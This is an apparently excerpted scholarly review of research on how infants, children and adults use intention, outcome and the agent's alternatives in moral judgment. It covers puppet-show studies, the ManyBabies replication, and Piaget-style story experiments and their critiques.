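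Hamlin and colleagues compare the accounts by treating each infant's choice as the toss of a weighted coin. With the percentages in the table as the weights, the choices are about 220 times as likely under the full model as under the account on which infants ignore the elephants' knowledge. This difference comes entirely from the 30 infants in the middle condition, the only one for which the two accounts predict different choices. Those infants showed no preference. As Woo and colleagues point out about earlier work of this kind, infants may also choose at random because they don't understand the scene. This is one reason the shelf experiment was designed so that infants' preferences would reverse instead of disappearing.

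### Toddlers and false beliefs

Observers find it harder to understand a helper who has a false belief about where the toy is than one who simply doesn't know. They must keep in mind a belief that differs from both reality and what they themselves believe. Psychologists disagree about whether toddlers can do this, and many attempts to replicate the evidence for this ability have failed.

Woo and Spelke (2022), in *Toddlers’ social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, tested 118 fifteen-month-olds in three preregistered experiments. In filmed puppet shows, a bear repeatedly goes for one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watch. The bear leaves, and a pair of hands swaps the toys. When the bear returns, one rabbit opens the box that now holds the toy the bear wants, and the other opens the box that used to hold it.

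If the rabbits saw the swap, the one that gives the bear its toy is being helpful. If they were away, both must think the toy is still in its old place. The rabbit that opens the old box is trying to help and fails, while the other gives the bear its toy by mistake. In the first experiment, toddlers chose a rabbit by reaching for it. When the rabbits had seen the swap, 17 of 22 reached for the one that produced the toy. When the rabbits had missed it, 19 of 24 reached for the one that opened the old box.

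In the first experiment, the boxes were transparent when the rabbits knew about the swap and opaque when they did not, so toddlers in the second group might have thought that the bear wanted the box itself. The second experiment avoided this problem by using opaque boxes throughout. Its 48 toddlers watched at home over video calls and could not reach for a puppet, so Woo and Spelke measured how long they looked at each rabbit afterwards. Toddlers gave the well-meaning rabbit 58% of their looking time when the rabbits knew about the swap and 57% when they did not.

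But children may have preferred the well-meaning but mistaken rabbit because it copied the bear by going to the box that the bear used to approach. Other research has found that infants like imitators. So in the third experiment the hands swapped the toys twice. The rabbits saw the first swap but missed the second, which put the toys back where they had started. This time the well-meaning rabbit went to the box that the bear had never approached, and the 24 toddlers still looked at that rabbit more (58%).

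Woo and Spelke also showed much the same events to 55 children aged six and seven, who could explain what they saw. Nearly all of them correctly predicted where the rabbits would look for the toy, and they mostly favoured the well-meaning rabbit when asked which one was nicer or which they liked. So older children understand the films as intended. This doesn't show that toddlers do too, though the simpler explanations are rather contrived by the third experiment.

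Woo and Spelke propose that toddlers keep better track of beliefs when those beliefs affect how one character treats another. This would explain why toddlers succeed here but have failed in less social tasks. Woo and Spelke know of no experiment that tests the proposal directly in infants or toddlers.

### The large replication

ManyBabies is a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Its fourth project, reported in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025), repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents, with a plan registered in advance. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, and the analysis included 567 of them. It excluded 44% of the infants, about the same share as in Woo and colleagues' first shelf experiment.

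In the social condition, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other.

*Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) withdraws a finding that could have been used to defend the 2007 result. The original article reported that infants who had habituated, meaning that they watched until their interest dropped, seemed more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher than infants who had not (53.29% against 49.21%). This left open the possibility that the 2007 effect might appear in infants who had taken in the scenes properly. However, the published estimate applied only to the control condition, where nobody helps anybody. Across both conditions, habituation had no detectable effect (b =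 0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.63), although the data are only slightly more likely if it has no effect than if it has one. The study's conclusions did not change.

Before this replication, researchers could attribute the occasional failure to chance. Woo and Spelke cite a 2018 meta-analysis that found an overall preference for helpful characters, and an argument by Margoni and Shepperd that a real preference would produce about as many failed replications as researchers had seen. Chance is a poor explanation for a failure in a study this large. Even if only half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way, so the study would be very unlikely to miss a preference shared by two in three infants.

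The original figures now look too high. If two-thirds of infants really preferred the helper, 26 or more infants would choose it in only about one in 800 samples of 28. Either something about the original laboratory's procedure produced an unusually strong preference, or chance made a weak or nonexistent preference look strong.

ManyBabies replaced the live puppets with films so that infants everywhere saw the same thing, but young babies may get less out of a screen. Woo and Spelke's toddlers did show such preferences after watching films, though they were at least three and a half months older than any infant in the replication. Age is another possible explanation, and Lucca and colleagues allow that the preference may develop later than researchers had thought. However, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had already tried the hill experiment with 15-month-olds in 2020 and failed to replicate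 the original finding.

The hill experiment may also be a poor test of whether infants judge by intention. Scarf and colleagues argued in 2012 that infants in the original study were responding to the climber's happy bouncing at the top of the hill after the helper's push, rather than to the help itself. Babies may like whichever character they associate with the bouncing. When Scarf's team had the climber bounce at the bottom instead, infants favoured the hinderer. However, the climber's eyes in their version could roll freely, whereas the original climber gazed up the hill, so their infants may not have understood where it was trying to go. If the preference depends on such details, it is less robust than the early reports suggested.

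The replication did not test whether infants judge by intention. It included no failed attempts, accidents or mistaken helpers, and an infant who shows no preference on the hill might still show one when a puppet is struggling with a box. But the result also casts doubt on studies that did test intention, because most of those with infants under one use the same kind of choice, with around 30 infants or fewer in each comparison, and many come from Hamlin's laboratory or its collaborators. In 2015 another team, Salvadori and colleagues, also failed to replicate a study by Hamlin and Wynn that had used the box and the ball. A general liking for helpers cannot explain the specific patterns in the shelf and elephant experiments, but with samples of that size, other laboratories need to repeat them before anyone relies on them. Woo and Spelke's results are more secure because they found the same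 preference three times, with two different measures, though also in a single laboratory.

Some evidence comes from how infants respond to people who interact with them directly, rather than to helpers and hinderers they watch. Margoni and Surian (2016), in *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments*, review experiments in which an adult is either unwilling or unable to please the infant. Infants respond differently to the two, although the outcome is the same. In *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy*, infants preferred to help a person who had meant to give them a toy, even if the toy never reached them. These findings, which the replication does not affect, suggest that young children can tell a good intention from a good outcome, at least when the action is directed at them.

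### Liking and judging

An experimenter who holds out two puppets to an infant usually asks "Who do you like?" Cushman asked adults nothing like this about Jenny. A ten-month-old presumably doesn't understand the words, but reaching for a puppet is better evidence of which one the infant likes than of which one the infant thinks did something wrong.

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom were fairly careful on this point. In a passage Goldman quotes in *Origins of morality puppet show style*, they say that infants' evaluations share at least "one crucial component" of genuine moral judgments: they do not stem from the infant's own experience with the characters. The infant has nothing to gain or lose from what happens to the climber. This is a real similarity, but impartial preferences need not be moral. A spectator with no stake in a tennis match may prefer the more graceful player without thinking the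 other has behaved badly.

The method also shows only which character infants prefer. The 23 of 32 infants who chose the clumsy dog over the deliberate one may have excused the accident, or they may have disliked both dogs and disliked the deliberate one more. Adults make a similar comparison when they call the accidental poisoner less blameworthy than the intentional one, but researchers can also ask adults whether the accidental poisoner deserves any blame, and they have no way to ask infants such a question.

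An infant's choice is closest to a judgment of character, of the kinds of judgment Malle distinguishes. Woo and Spelke interpret it similarly. A puppet's intentions help predict what it will do next, and so whether it would make a good partner. An infant could care about intentions for this reason without any idea of duty or blame.

A few findings go a little beyond infants' own preferences. Woo and colleagues cite an experiment by Choi and Luo in which 13-month-olds expected other characters to avoid someone who had done harm on purpose, but not someone who had done it by accident. Infants may therefore also use intention to predict how others will react, though this doesn't show that they think the harmer deserves to be shunned.

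Hamlin drew a bolder conclusion in a 2013 review, *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, whose subtitle refers to evidence for an "innate moral core". LMU Munich, Markus Paulus's university, announced the ManyBabies result under a title that suggests the opposite, *Study Challenges the Idea of Innate Morality*. Puppet choices are not enough to support either conclusion. A preference at eight months need not be innate, because infants that age have already had time to learn from the people around them. A missing preference at ten months doesn't rule out an innate capacity, which could mature later, as walking does.

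The toddler findings also seem to conflict with what slightly older children say. In spoken tasks, children under about four tend to condemn whoever caused a harm, even by accident. The two results may be compatible, because the toddlers never had to judge a harm. Woo and Spelke's well-meaning rabbit did nothing worse than open the wrong box, and a child might forgive that while still condemning someone who broke a toy or hurt a friend by mistake.

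## How children move from outcome to intention

The evidence that young children judge accidents harshly comes from spoken tasks, most of them based on stories that Piaget published in 1932. He told children about two characters and asked which was naughtier. In one pair, a boy accidentally knocks over fifteen cups while opening a door, and a disobedient child breaks one. In another, one child makes a large ink stain by accident and the other makes a tiny one on purpose. Younger children picked whoever had done more damage. Between about eight and ten, children began to pick the one who had meant to misbehave. This is the outcome-to-intention shift, and psychologists still disagree about whether children's idea of wrongdoing changes or only their ability to apply it.

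Piaget thought children's idea of wrongness itself changes. According to Cushman and colleagues' summary of his account, young children equate morality with obeying adults. They see that adults' punishment usually follows damage, so they think damage makes an act wrong. Later, having to get along with other children as equals forces them to consider other people's points of view. Piaget wrote that a child starts to judge by intention "when he tries to please rather than to obey".

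The stories are weak evidence that young children ignore intention. Both intention and damage differ between the two stories, so a child who picks John may have noticed his good intentions and decided that fourteen extra cups matter more. Neither child in the cup stories meant to break anything, and the second child's bad intention was only to disobey. Piaget also left children to infer the intentions, and stories of this kind usually end with the outcome, so it is freshest in memory. When later researchers stated the intentions outright or told the outcome first, children relied more on intention. When the damage was equal, even some three-year-olds took intention into account.

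With these corrections, the shift appears at a younger age but does not disappear. The claim that children shift from outcome to intention has a strong version, that young children judge mainly by outcome, and a weak version, that they give outcome more weight relative to intention than adults do.

### Naughtiness and punishment

Cushman and colleagues tested 293 children aged four to eight at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accidental harm and one about an attempted harm. In one pair of stories, a boy throws a ball towards the bin where it belongs and breaks his mother's mirror, while another boy throws a ball at the mirror but the ball lands in the bin. After each story, the experimenter checked that the child knew what the character had wanted and what had happened, then asked two yes-or-no questions, whether the character was "a bad, naughty boy" and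 whether he should be punished.

Four-year-olds found this hard. The researchers had to discard 28% of four-year-olds' responses because the children got the facts wrong, compared with 10% for the whole sample. In a preliminary study, the most common mistake was to deny that a boy wanted to break the mirror when the story had said that he did.

Older children condemned accidents less and attempts more than younger children did, but which judgment changed depended on the order of the stories. In the first story a child heard, only judgments of accidents changed with age (r = −0.40), while about 70% of children condemned a failed attempt at every age from four to eight. In the second story, only judgments of attempts changed. Cushman and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They rely on the first story because no previous story could have influenced the child's answer, and because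 three earlier studies had also found a change only in judgments of accidents.

The two questions also drew different answers. The table gives the share of children who said yes to the very first question they heard.

| | Naughty | Should be punished |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidental harm** | 34% | 53% |
| **Attempted harm** | 77% | 56% |

Like adults, the children gave outcome more weight when deciding on punishment. Four-year-olds did not distinguish between the two questions in this way. The gap for accidents and the gap for attempts add up to 26 percentage points at age five, rising to 46 at age eight.

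Cushman and colleagues' constraint hypothesis is that children acquire a new concept of wrongness based on the agent's state of mind. Children first use this concept to judge whether someone is naughty. It then affects their judgments of punishment, because a child who has decided that someone isn't naughty becomes reluctant to punish them. The parallel hypothesis is instead that children start considering intention in both judgments at the same time, as we would expect if they are merely getting better at inferring what other people are thinking or at controlling their own impulses.

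To choose between the two, they used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things runs through a third. Roughly,

c = c′ + (a × b)

Here c is the total effect of age on punishing accidents, a is the effect of age on calling the culprit naughty, b is the effect of calling him naughty on punishing him, and c′ is any effect of age that remains once naughtiness is held constant. The mediated share is a × b divided by c. Naughtiness accounted for 98% of the link between age and punishment, whereas punishment accounted for only 27% of the link between age and naughtiness. In first stories alone, the figures were 75% and 28%. The argument for a change in moral concepts is that thinking about minds and suppressing a first reaction should be as hard when judging naughtiness as when judging punishment, so neither skill alone explains why the mediation is much stronger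 in one direction.

Each child took part only once, which weakens the argument because the researchers could not observe judgments of naughtiness changing before judgments of punishment. The lopsided result could also arise if both questions measured the same growing respect for intention, but children answered the punishment question less consistently, perhaps because some were guessing what their parents would do. Controlling for naughtiness judgments would then remove most of the effect of age on punishment judgments, but not the reverse. The punishment figures in the table are both close to 50%, which would fit inconsistent answers. Cushman and colleagues reply that the four-year-olds in their preliminary study understood the question, since they punished deliberate harm far more often than harmless conduct (70% against 17%). But children can understand a question and still answer inconsistently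 when intention and outcome conflict.

The order of the questions provides better evidence. Of the children asked first whether the accidental culprit was naughty, 30% went on to punish him, compared with 52% of those asked first about punishment. Judgments of naughtiness hardly depended on the order (27% and 24%). The effect on punishment appeared from age five but not at four, as the constraint hypothesis predicts.

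If four-year-olds had no concept of wrongness based on intention, it is unclear why some of them condemned failed attempts, such as that of the boy whose ball landed safely in the bin. Cushman and colleagues tentatively suggest that small children react to bad acts much as they react to bad outcomes. They may recognize specific forbidden acts, such as pushing, or they may recognize malice. A failed attempt can trigger this reaction. An accident doesn't, but the child can still be cross about the broken mirror. To excuse the boy who broke it, the child has to treat the absence of a bad intention as a reason not to blame him.

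### A question about the outcome

Some of the most cited evidence for the strong version comes from two earlier studies, Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996) and Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson (2001). In one story, Kevin wants to scare his friend Rob with a tarantula, but the shopkeeper puts a puppy in the gift box by mistake and Rob is delighted. The researchers then asked, "Is it okay for Kevin to give Rob a puppy?" Most children based their answers on outcome alone, but so did 75% of the adults in the earlier study and 92% in the later one. The adults' answers should have raised doubts about the question, because giving someone a puppy is okay whatever Kevin intended.

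Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016), in *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording*, repeated both studies with 138 English children and 31 adults. Each participant heard four stories. The experimenter asked the original question after two stories, and after the other two asked about the character, for example "Is Kevin good, bad or just okay?" The question about punishment stayed the same. The table shows how often judgments followed the outcome, calculated from the paired judgments the study reports.

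| Judgment | 4–5 years | 5–6 years | 7–8 years | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, original question | 97% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Acceptability, question about the character | 46% | 29% | 16% | 12% |
| Punishment, after the original question | 56% | 58% | 44% | 27% |
| Punishment, after the question about the character | 45% | 47% | 30% | 19% |

Adults and four-year-olds gave the same answers in the top row, so it provides almost no evidence about moral development. In the second row, even the youngest children relied on intention about as often as on outcome, which contradicts the strong claim that children start out judging mainly by outcome. The weaker claim, that children rely on outcome less as they get older, is well supported, since outcome-based judgments fall from nearly half to about an eighth.

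Nobes and his co-authors also suspected that children who said an accident should be punished were thinking about what parents know, since parents often see only the broken cup. So whenever somebody made an outcome-based judgment of punishment, the experimenter asked whether the parents should tell the character off if they found out what the character had been trying to do. The four- and five-year-olds switched to an intention-based answer 72% of the time, and the adults 93%. These figures may overstate the support for this explanation, because the experimenter reminded people of the intention just before they answered, but didn't similarly remind those who had first judged by intention of the outcome. At the least, these children could use intention when somebody pointed it out.

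Nobes and colleagues acknowledge that wording does not explain the Boston results, since Cushman's team had asked about the character all along, but they question the team's interpretation. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Moore found elsewhere that judgments of punishment relied more on intention when the punishment question came before the acceptability question. Under the constraint hypothesis, judging the character first should have made punishment more lenient towards accidents, as it did in Boston. The best evidence for the hypothesis will remain in dispute until somebody explains why the two teams found opposite effects of order.

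### Carelessness and forgotten intentions

Children may think John should have opened the door more gently. If so, they are blaming him for negligence, even though they seem to be judging him by the number of cups he broke. In *The influence of negligence, intention, and outcome on children's moral judgments*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Pawson (2009) varied all three factors in stories for 139 people, from three-year-olds to adults. The stories involved bicycle crashes, games of catch and dropped cups, and the character was either very careful or careless, for instance stacking cups in one hand without paying attention. Participants of all ages relied mainly on intention, and only two young children judged solely by outcome.

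Children often took a bad outcome as proof of carelessness even when the experimenter had told them that the character was careful. *Young children's moral understanding more sophisticated than previously thought* (Jarrett, 2009) reports the researchers' view that the children lacked practical knowledge rather than moral understanding, because small children may not have grasped that careful people have accidents too. Adults make a similar inference when they think worse of a mother because her son drowned, though they presumably know that careful people can have accidents.

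Children are also more likely to excuse an accident that the person could not have foreseen. *Intention Attribution and the Development of Moral Evaluation* (Hilton and Kuhlmeier, 2019) cites a study by Yuill and Perner in which three-year-olds blamed people less for unforeseeable accidents than for deliberate harm. Only six- and seven-year-olds also blamed people less for foreseeable accidents. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of accident will therefore underestimate what three-year-olds can do.

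In *The Development of Intention-Based Morality*, Nobes, Panagiotaki and Engelhardt (2017) then tried to remove the remaining obstacles one at a time. They kept the question about the character. In their first experiment, with 75 participants, they added a question just before the moral questions about what the character had been trying to do, and corrected wrong answers. In the second, with 99 other participants, they also used words and drawings to show the character taking care. For example, a girl who accidentally hits her pet first holds it carefully to avoid hurting it.

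In both experiments, even four- and five-year-olds judged someone who caused harm by accident more favorably than someone who tried to cause harm and failed. The researchers measured the effect of intention on punishment by subtracting the rating for accidents from the rating for attempts, on a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 2 (a lot of trouble). Across all ages, this difference rose from 0.33 in the 2016 study to 0.58 with the reminder and 0.78 with both the reminder and the information about care. The rise from 0.33 to 0.78 is statistically reliable. The step from 0.58 to 0.78 is not reliable by itself, and the children came from different schools. In the second experiment, five- and six-year-olds relied on intention as much as adults did when judging punishment.

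Two of the results are hard for all sides to explain. The changes affected judgments of punishment but had no detectable effect on judgments of how good or bad the character was. Five- and six-year-olds also matched the adult pattern when judging punishment but not yet when judging the character, the opposite of the sequence Cushman and colleagues propose. But the reminders and the information about care helped all ages about equally, so inattention and suspected negligence do not explain why young children differ from adults. Nobes and colleagues concede that the weak version of the shift remains tenable.

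Misunderstanding may explain some of the remaining reliance on outcomes. In the first experiment, about a quarter of the youngest children's outcome-based judgments of punishment came from children who got the intention wrong when asked again right afterwards. In the second, roughly a third of answers from children under seven described the character as careless just after the children had heard the opposite.

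### Puppets instead of stories

If following a story is part of the difficulty, children should do better when they can see what happens. *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, by Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin, describes live puppet shows for three- and four-year-olds in Vancouver. The shows used the same puppets infants had watched, with helpers and hinderers at a box that held a toy. Unlike the infants, these children could tell the experimenter which puppet they liked, which was nicer and which should get in trouble. The experimenter asked each question twice, so a child could give zero, one or two intention-based answers, and guessing would average one.

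The main test compared a failed helper with a failed hinderer. Four-year-olds called the failed helper nicer and wanted the hinderer to get in trouble, averaging 1.79 out of 2 on each question. Three-year-olds scored close to chance (1.21 and 1.25). In that version, the hinderer slammed the lid once, while the helper tugged at it three times. When the hinderer also slammed it three times, a new group of three-year-olds averaged 1.58 on each question. So three-year-olds can put intention ahead of outcome when the intention is very clear.

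When both puppets had the same intention, children could distinguish them only by outcome, and they relied on it less than one would expect from Piaget's theory. Four-year-olds preferred a helper who succeeded to one who failed. Neither age group distinguished between a hinderer who succeeded and one who failed.

Every puppet in these experiments acts on purpose. The failures are failed attempts rather than accidents, and most four-year-olds at the Boston museum also condemned failed attempts. A child with only the smoke alarm for bad acts could pick out the puppet slamming the lid. An experiment that Van de Vondervoort and Hamlin cite is more relevant to accidents. Without having to be asked for a verdict, three- and four-year-olds were more likely to correct a punishment if the culprit had done the harm by accident than if he had done it on purpose.

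Children's liking followed intention less reliably than their judgments of niceness and trouble did. Three-year-olds who called the successful helper nicer than the failed hinderer did not reliably like it more. Infant studies rely on liking, which is unlikely to be a sensitive measure at eight months if it is the least reliable of the three at three years. Partner choice may differ from liking. *An Earlier Role for Intent in Children's Partner Choice Versus Punishment* (Martin, Leddy et al., 2021) found that intention affects children's choice of partners at an earlier age than it affects their punishments.

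### Slips and false beliefs

Someone who trips and knocks over a vase does not act intentionally at all. Someone who throws away a bag without knowing that it contains another child's treat means to throw away the bag, but not the treat. Killen, Mulvey and colleagues used the second kind of case in a 2011 study of what they called the accidental transgressor, and Hilton and Kuhlmeier report that children do not reliably judge such cases as adults do until after the age of five. The shopkeeper's mix-up with the puppy and Grace's accidental poisoning of her co-worker are also cases of this kind.

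Proft and Rakoczy (2019), in *The ontogeny of intent-based normative judgments*, argue that these cases require an extra step of reasoning:

- Slip: she did not act intentionally → she is less to blame.
- False belief: she believed something false → she did not intend this outcome → she is less to blame.

In their first study, 70 five-year-olds, 70 seven-year-olds and 48 adults in Göttingen heard about Grandma's flowers, which die if anyone gives them blue fertilizer. Lisa uses the blue fertilizer on purpose. Kathrin goes to get the yellow fertilizer, trips against the shelf and knocks down a box of the blue. Maja takes a yellow box without knowing that it contains blue fertilizer. Each participant compared Lisa with either Kathrin or Maja, and rated how wrong each act was, how mean each girl was and how much punishment she deserved.

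Adults made about as much allowance for a slip as for a false belief, while children made more allowance for the slip. Five-year-olds judged Maja and Lisa almost the same. The average difference was 0.67 points out of a possible 9, and it was not reliably above zero. Participants of all ages also gave intention less weight when the act merely broke an arbitrary rule, such as a rule that a picture of an elephant must be painted blue. Adults treat strict-liability offences similarly, so children may be learning early that state of mind matters little under some rules.

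Five-year-olds might have failed to excuse Maja because they did not see that the outcome was unintended, because they saw this but did not think it mattered, or because they could understand both points but did not connect them unprompted. Proft and Rakoczy tested these steps separately. They asked 32 other five-year-olds whether each girl had intentionally poured the blue fertilizer on the flowers. Children said yes about two-thirds of the time for the deliberate culprit and one-third of the time for the mistaken one, which is only slightly better than guessing.

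In a final study of 74 five-year-olds, some children answered this question before they judged the girls, and the experimenter confirmed or corrected the answer. These children made as much allowance for a false belief as other children made for a slip. Without the prompt, children again made less allowance for a false belief than for a slip.

Proft and Rakoczy conclude that five-year-olds have the necessary concepts and only lack the ability to link the steps on their own. The prompt does show that five-year-olds accept lack of intention as an excuse. It is less convincing evidence that they can take the first step, recognising that the girl did not act intentionally, because the experimenter told this to any child who got it wrong. A child who can finish the reasoning once an adult has supplied half of it is still some way from judging her fairly without help.

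### The U-shaped curve

If infants favour good intentions, preschoolers favour good outcomes and older children favour good intentions again, then the use of intention follows a U-shaped curve with age. Margoni and Surian distinguish two explanations. The emergence view, which they attribute to Cushman and colleagues, is that a new moral concept develops in the preschool years. The expression view, which they prefer, is that children have the concept from infancy but spoken tasks prevent them from showing it. To answer an experimenter, a child must understand the question, remember the intention and hold back the answer that a striking outcome suggests. The self-control needed to hold back that answer, which is part of executive function, is still weak at three.

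Margoni and Surian draw a parallel with false beliefs. Three-year-olds fail the standard spoken tests, although infants seem to pass tests that measure only where they look. They also find the alternative explanations implausible, because children would have to gain a preference for intention, lose it and gain it back, or else develop two unrelated systems that do the same job.

Some evidence from older children supports the expression view. The 2017 study by Nobes and colleagues cites an experiment by Gvozdic and others in which, after training that included a warning not to "focus too much" on the consequences, children aged five to eight judged much as adults do. Adults condemn accidents more when they are distracted, as expected if excusing an accident takes self-control. But the expression view does not easily explain the museum results, since poor self-control should affect judgments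 of naughtiness and punishment alike. The children in the training experiment may also have learned from the warning which answer the adults wanted.

Margoni and Surian acknowledge that their argument assumes a "rich interpretation" of the infant studies, on which babies who reach for a well-meaning puppet are applying a concept of moral goodness. They wrote before the ManyBabies replication found no preference for helpers. If the infant preference is unreliable, the evidence no longer suggests a U-shaped curve, only a steady rise with age. Children would not have to lose an ability and regain it, so the emergence view would no longer look strange. The expression view would lose its main argument but would not be refuted, because the evidence that wording, reminders and prompts affect the judgments of four- and five-year-olds does not depend on the infant studies. That evidence shows that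 preschoolers can do more than Piaget thought, but not that they are born with the ability.

The curve might be misleading even if every infant finding were sound, because its points come from different tasks. Most of the infant evidence concerns failed attempts, as do the puppet shows for three- and four-year-olds. The main exception is the ten-month-olds' preference for the clumsy dog over the deliberate one, though they may have disliked both. At the museum, the change in how children judged the first story they heard appeared only for accidents. Judgments of failed attempts may therefore show no dip at any age. Hilton and Kuhlmeier add that the format also changes with age. Infants watch an agent grasp, fumble or look surprised, whereas preschoolers usually hear about the action and have to keep an unseen intention in mind while the outcome is described or drawn for them. A fair test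 of the U-shaped curve would show children of every age from one to eight the same accident, acted out in the same way.

Upbringing could also produce a dip. Margoni and Surian suggest that parents begin to hold children responsible at preschool age and correct them by pointing to the damage or the carelessness. Parents expect less of babies and pay more attention to the motives of older children. If so, the dip should be deeper where adults scold children for what they break than where adults ask what the children were trying to do. Visitors to a Boston museum, pupils at English schools and families in Göttingen and Vancouver are probably too alike in this respect to test the idea.

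## How the alternatives open to an agent change the judgment

A child who thinks John should have opened the door more gently to avoid breaking the fifteen cups is blaming him for not taking an alternative. Adults often make such complaints too, and their judgments change with what the agent could have done instead. How bad an act seems also affects what people think the agent could have done. Children notice how hard an act is before they turn two, but experiments suggest that they don't consider what choices a person had when judging that person until about age six.

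### What the agent should and could have prevented

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, describe blame as the end of a series of questions. People notice an event that violates a norm and ask whether an agent caused it. If a storm broke a window, for example, they stop there. If an agent broke it, they ask whether the agent did so intentionally. For an intentional act, they consider the agent's reasons and blame the agent less if those reasons justify the act. For an unintentional one, they ask whether the agent should have prevented the harm (obligation) and whether the agent could have done so (capacity).

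An earlier chapter by Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, gives the example of a pit bull that bites a child in a park. The owner did not directly harm the child, but dog owners have an obligation to control their dogs, and a leash would have prevented the bite. If the dog had been on a leash that snapped because of a hidden flaw, the owner would have had the obligation to prevent the bite but not the capacity. A stranger on a nearby bench who might have grabbed the dog's collar had some capacity but much less obligation. Capacity also varies in degree, since someone may foresee only part of a harm or be able to take only some of the steps that would prevent it.

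The evidence for capacity is better than the evidence for obligation. The chapter cites studies in which children as young as four consider foreseeability when assigning blame, and many others in which people blame an agent more for an outcome the agent could control. But most experiments use stories in which the agent plainly ought to prevent the harm, so they can't show what difference obligation makes. Hamilton reported in 1986 that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and get more of the blame for them. Rank is an imperfect test of obligation, though, because a manager usually has more power to prevent an accident as well as a stronger duty to do so.

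People also mention alternatives when they defend their blame. Malle and colleagues point out that people can call an act "just wrong" without giving a reason, but have to be able to say why a person deserves blame. In one of their examples, a speaker blamed a police department because "they could have nipped this in the bud".

Alternatives must matter for intentional acts too, although the model includes preventability only for unintentional harms. Ana smashed the car window on purpose and for an excellent reason, but people can't tell how far that reason excuses her until they consider the unlocked door. People must also consider the alternatives when they judge claims of self-defence and necessity.

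### The captain and his wife

Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, found that two agents with the same alternatives can seem unequally free. This would not happen if people simply identified the alternatives and then judged the agent. The researchers gave 400 people a story about a captain whose small ship will sink in a storm unless he makes it lighter. In one version, the only way to save the ship is to throw his wife's expensive cargo overboard. In the other, the only way is to throw his wife overboard. In both versions he does it and gets home safely.

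Both captains must throw something overboard or lose the ship. But on a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 5.56 to the statement that the captain was forced to throw the cargo overboard, and only 2.54 to the statement that he was forced to throw his wife overboard.

Phillips and colleagues attribute the difference to which alternatives people regard as relevant. Nobody considers every way an event could have gone differently. After a terrible presentation, it is relevant that the speakers could have prepared more, but not that a tornado could have interrupted them. Phillips and colleagues propose that an alternative seems more relevant if it replaces something morally bad with something good, as keeping the wife on board would but keeping the cargo on board would not. When asked directly, participants rated the relevance of the captain's option of not throwing his wife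 overboard at 5.72, compared with 3.43 for not throwing the cargo overboard.

In a statistical analysis, the relevance of alternatives explained part of the effect of morality on whether the captain seemed forced. But the data also fit the reverse order, in which people first decide whether he was forced and then adjust their view of which alternatives are relevant. To test whether relevance has its own effect, Phillips and colleagues used only the morally neutral versions of their stories. Some participants wrote about what else the agent could have done, while others summarized the story.

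The table gives average ratings for three such stories. In the second, a professor takes one of the last pens from a receptionist's desk, either with permission or against the rules, and the receptionist then has none when she needs one. In the third, a doctor disconnects a dying homeless man from a ventilator, either to preserve his dignity or out of contempt. A higher rating for the third story means people saw the doctor as ending the man's life rather than allowing it to end.

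| Judgment (1 to 7) | Neutral act | Bad act | Neutral act, after summarizing the story | Neutral act, after thinking of alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced | 5.56 | 2.54 | 6.17 | 5.46 |
| The professor caused the problem | 2.39 | 4.82 | 2.34 | 3.04 |
| The doctor ended the man's life | 3.01 | 4.54 | 2.90 | 3.46 |

Thinking about alternatives changed each judgment in the same direction as making the act immoral did, though only about a quarter to just over a third as much. Phillips and colleagues had expected a weaker effect because the manipulation was so slight. A more serious worry is that asking participants what else a professor could have done may suggest to them that he did something wrong, in which case the exercise isn't morally neutral. *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions* (Sytsma, 2023) re-examines these experiments and, without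 quite endorsing them, describes them as providing "what looks like compelling evidence".

### Whether blame comes first

These results could make the explanation of blame circular. According to this explanation, people blame the captain because they think he could have acted differently, but they think so partly because of how they judge his act.

The explanation is not circular if the moral judgment at the start differs from the one at the end. Malle and colleagues distinguish between evaluating an event and blaming a person for it. Someone can first judge that throwing a woman into the sea is terrible, then conclude that the captain should have considered not doing it, and only then blame him. On this reading, moral norms help determine which alternatives matter, and those alternatives help determine blame.

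The explanation really is circular if people blame the captain from the start. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, argues that people react to harmful events with spontaneous evaluations, which encourage them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. If so, participants may have condemned the captain first and then called him free to justify blaming him, in which case his alternatives would not be the reason they blamed him.

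Bernhard, LeBaron and Phillips (2021), in *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, tested how alternatives affect judgments of an agent's freedom, using a story in which nobody does anything wrong. Joe, a contestant on a survival show, must leave behind one of three items before a month on a desert island, and he leaves a ring. In one version the other items are an axe and a stuffed animal, so he could just as sensibly have left the stuffed animal. In another they are an axe and a fishing pole, so either alternative would have been foolish. Although Joe leaves the ring in both versions, people were more inclined to say that he had to when both alternatives were foolish. Across four studies, the more normal an agent's alternatives seemed, meaning either good or usual things to do, the freer people judged the agent to be.

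So people can disregard bad alternatives without wishing to blame someone. Such a wish may still make them do it more readily, since the case of Joe's ring doesn't rule out Alicke's process when there is real harm. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, Spellman suggests that blame may be a "bi-directional, iterative process" that depends on counterfactual thinking. A first impression of guilt would bring certain alternatives to mind, which would strengthen or weaken that impression, and so on.

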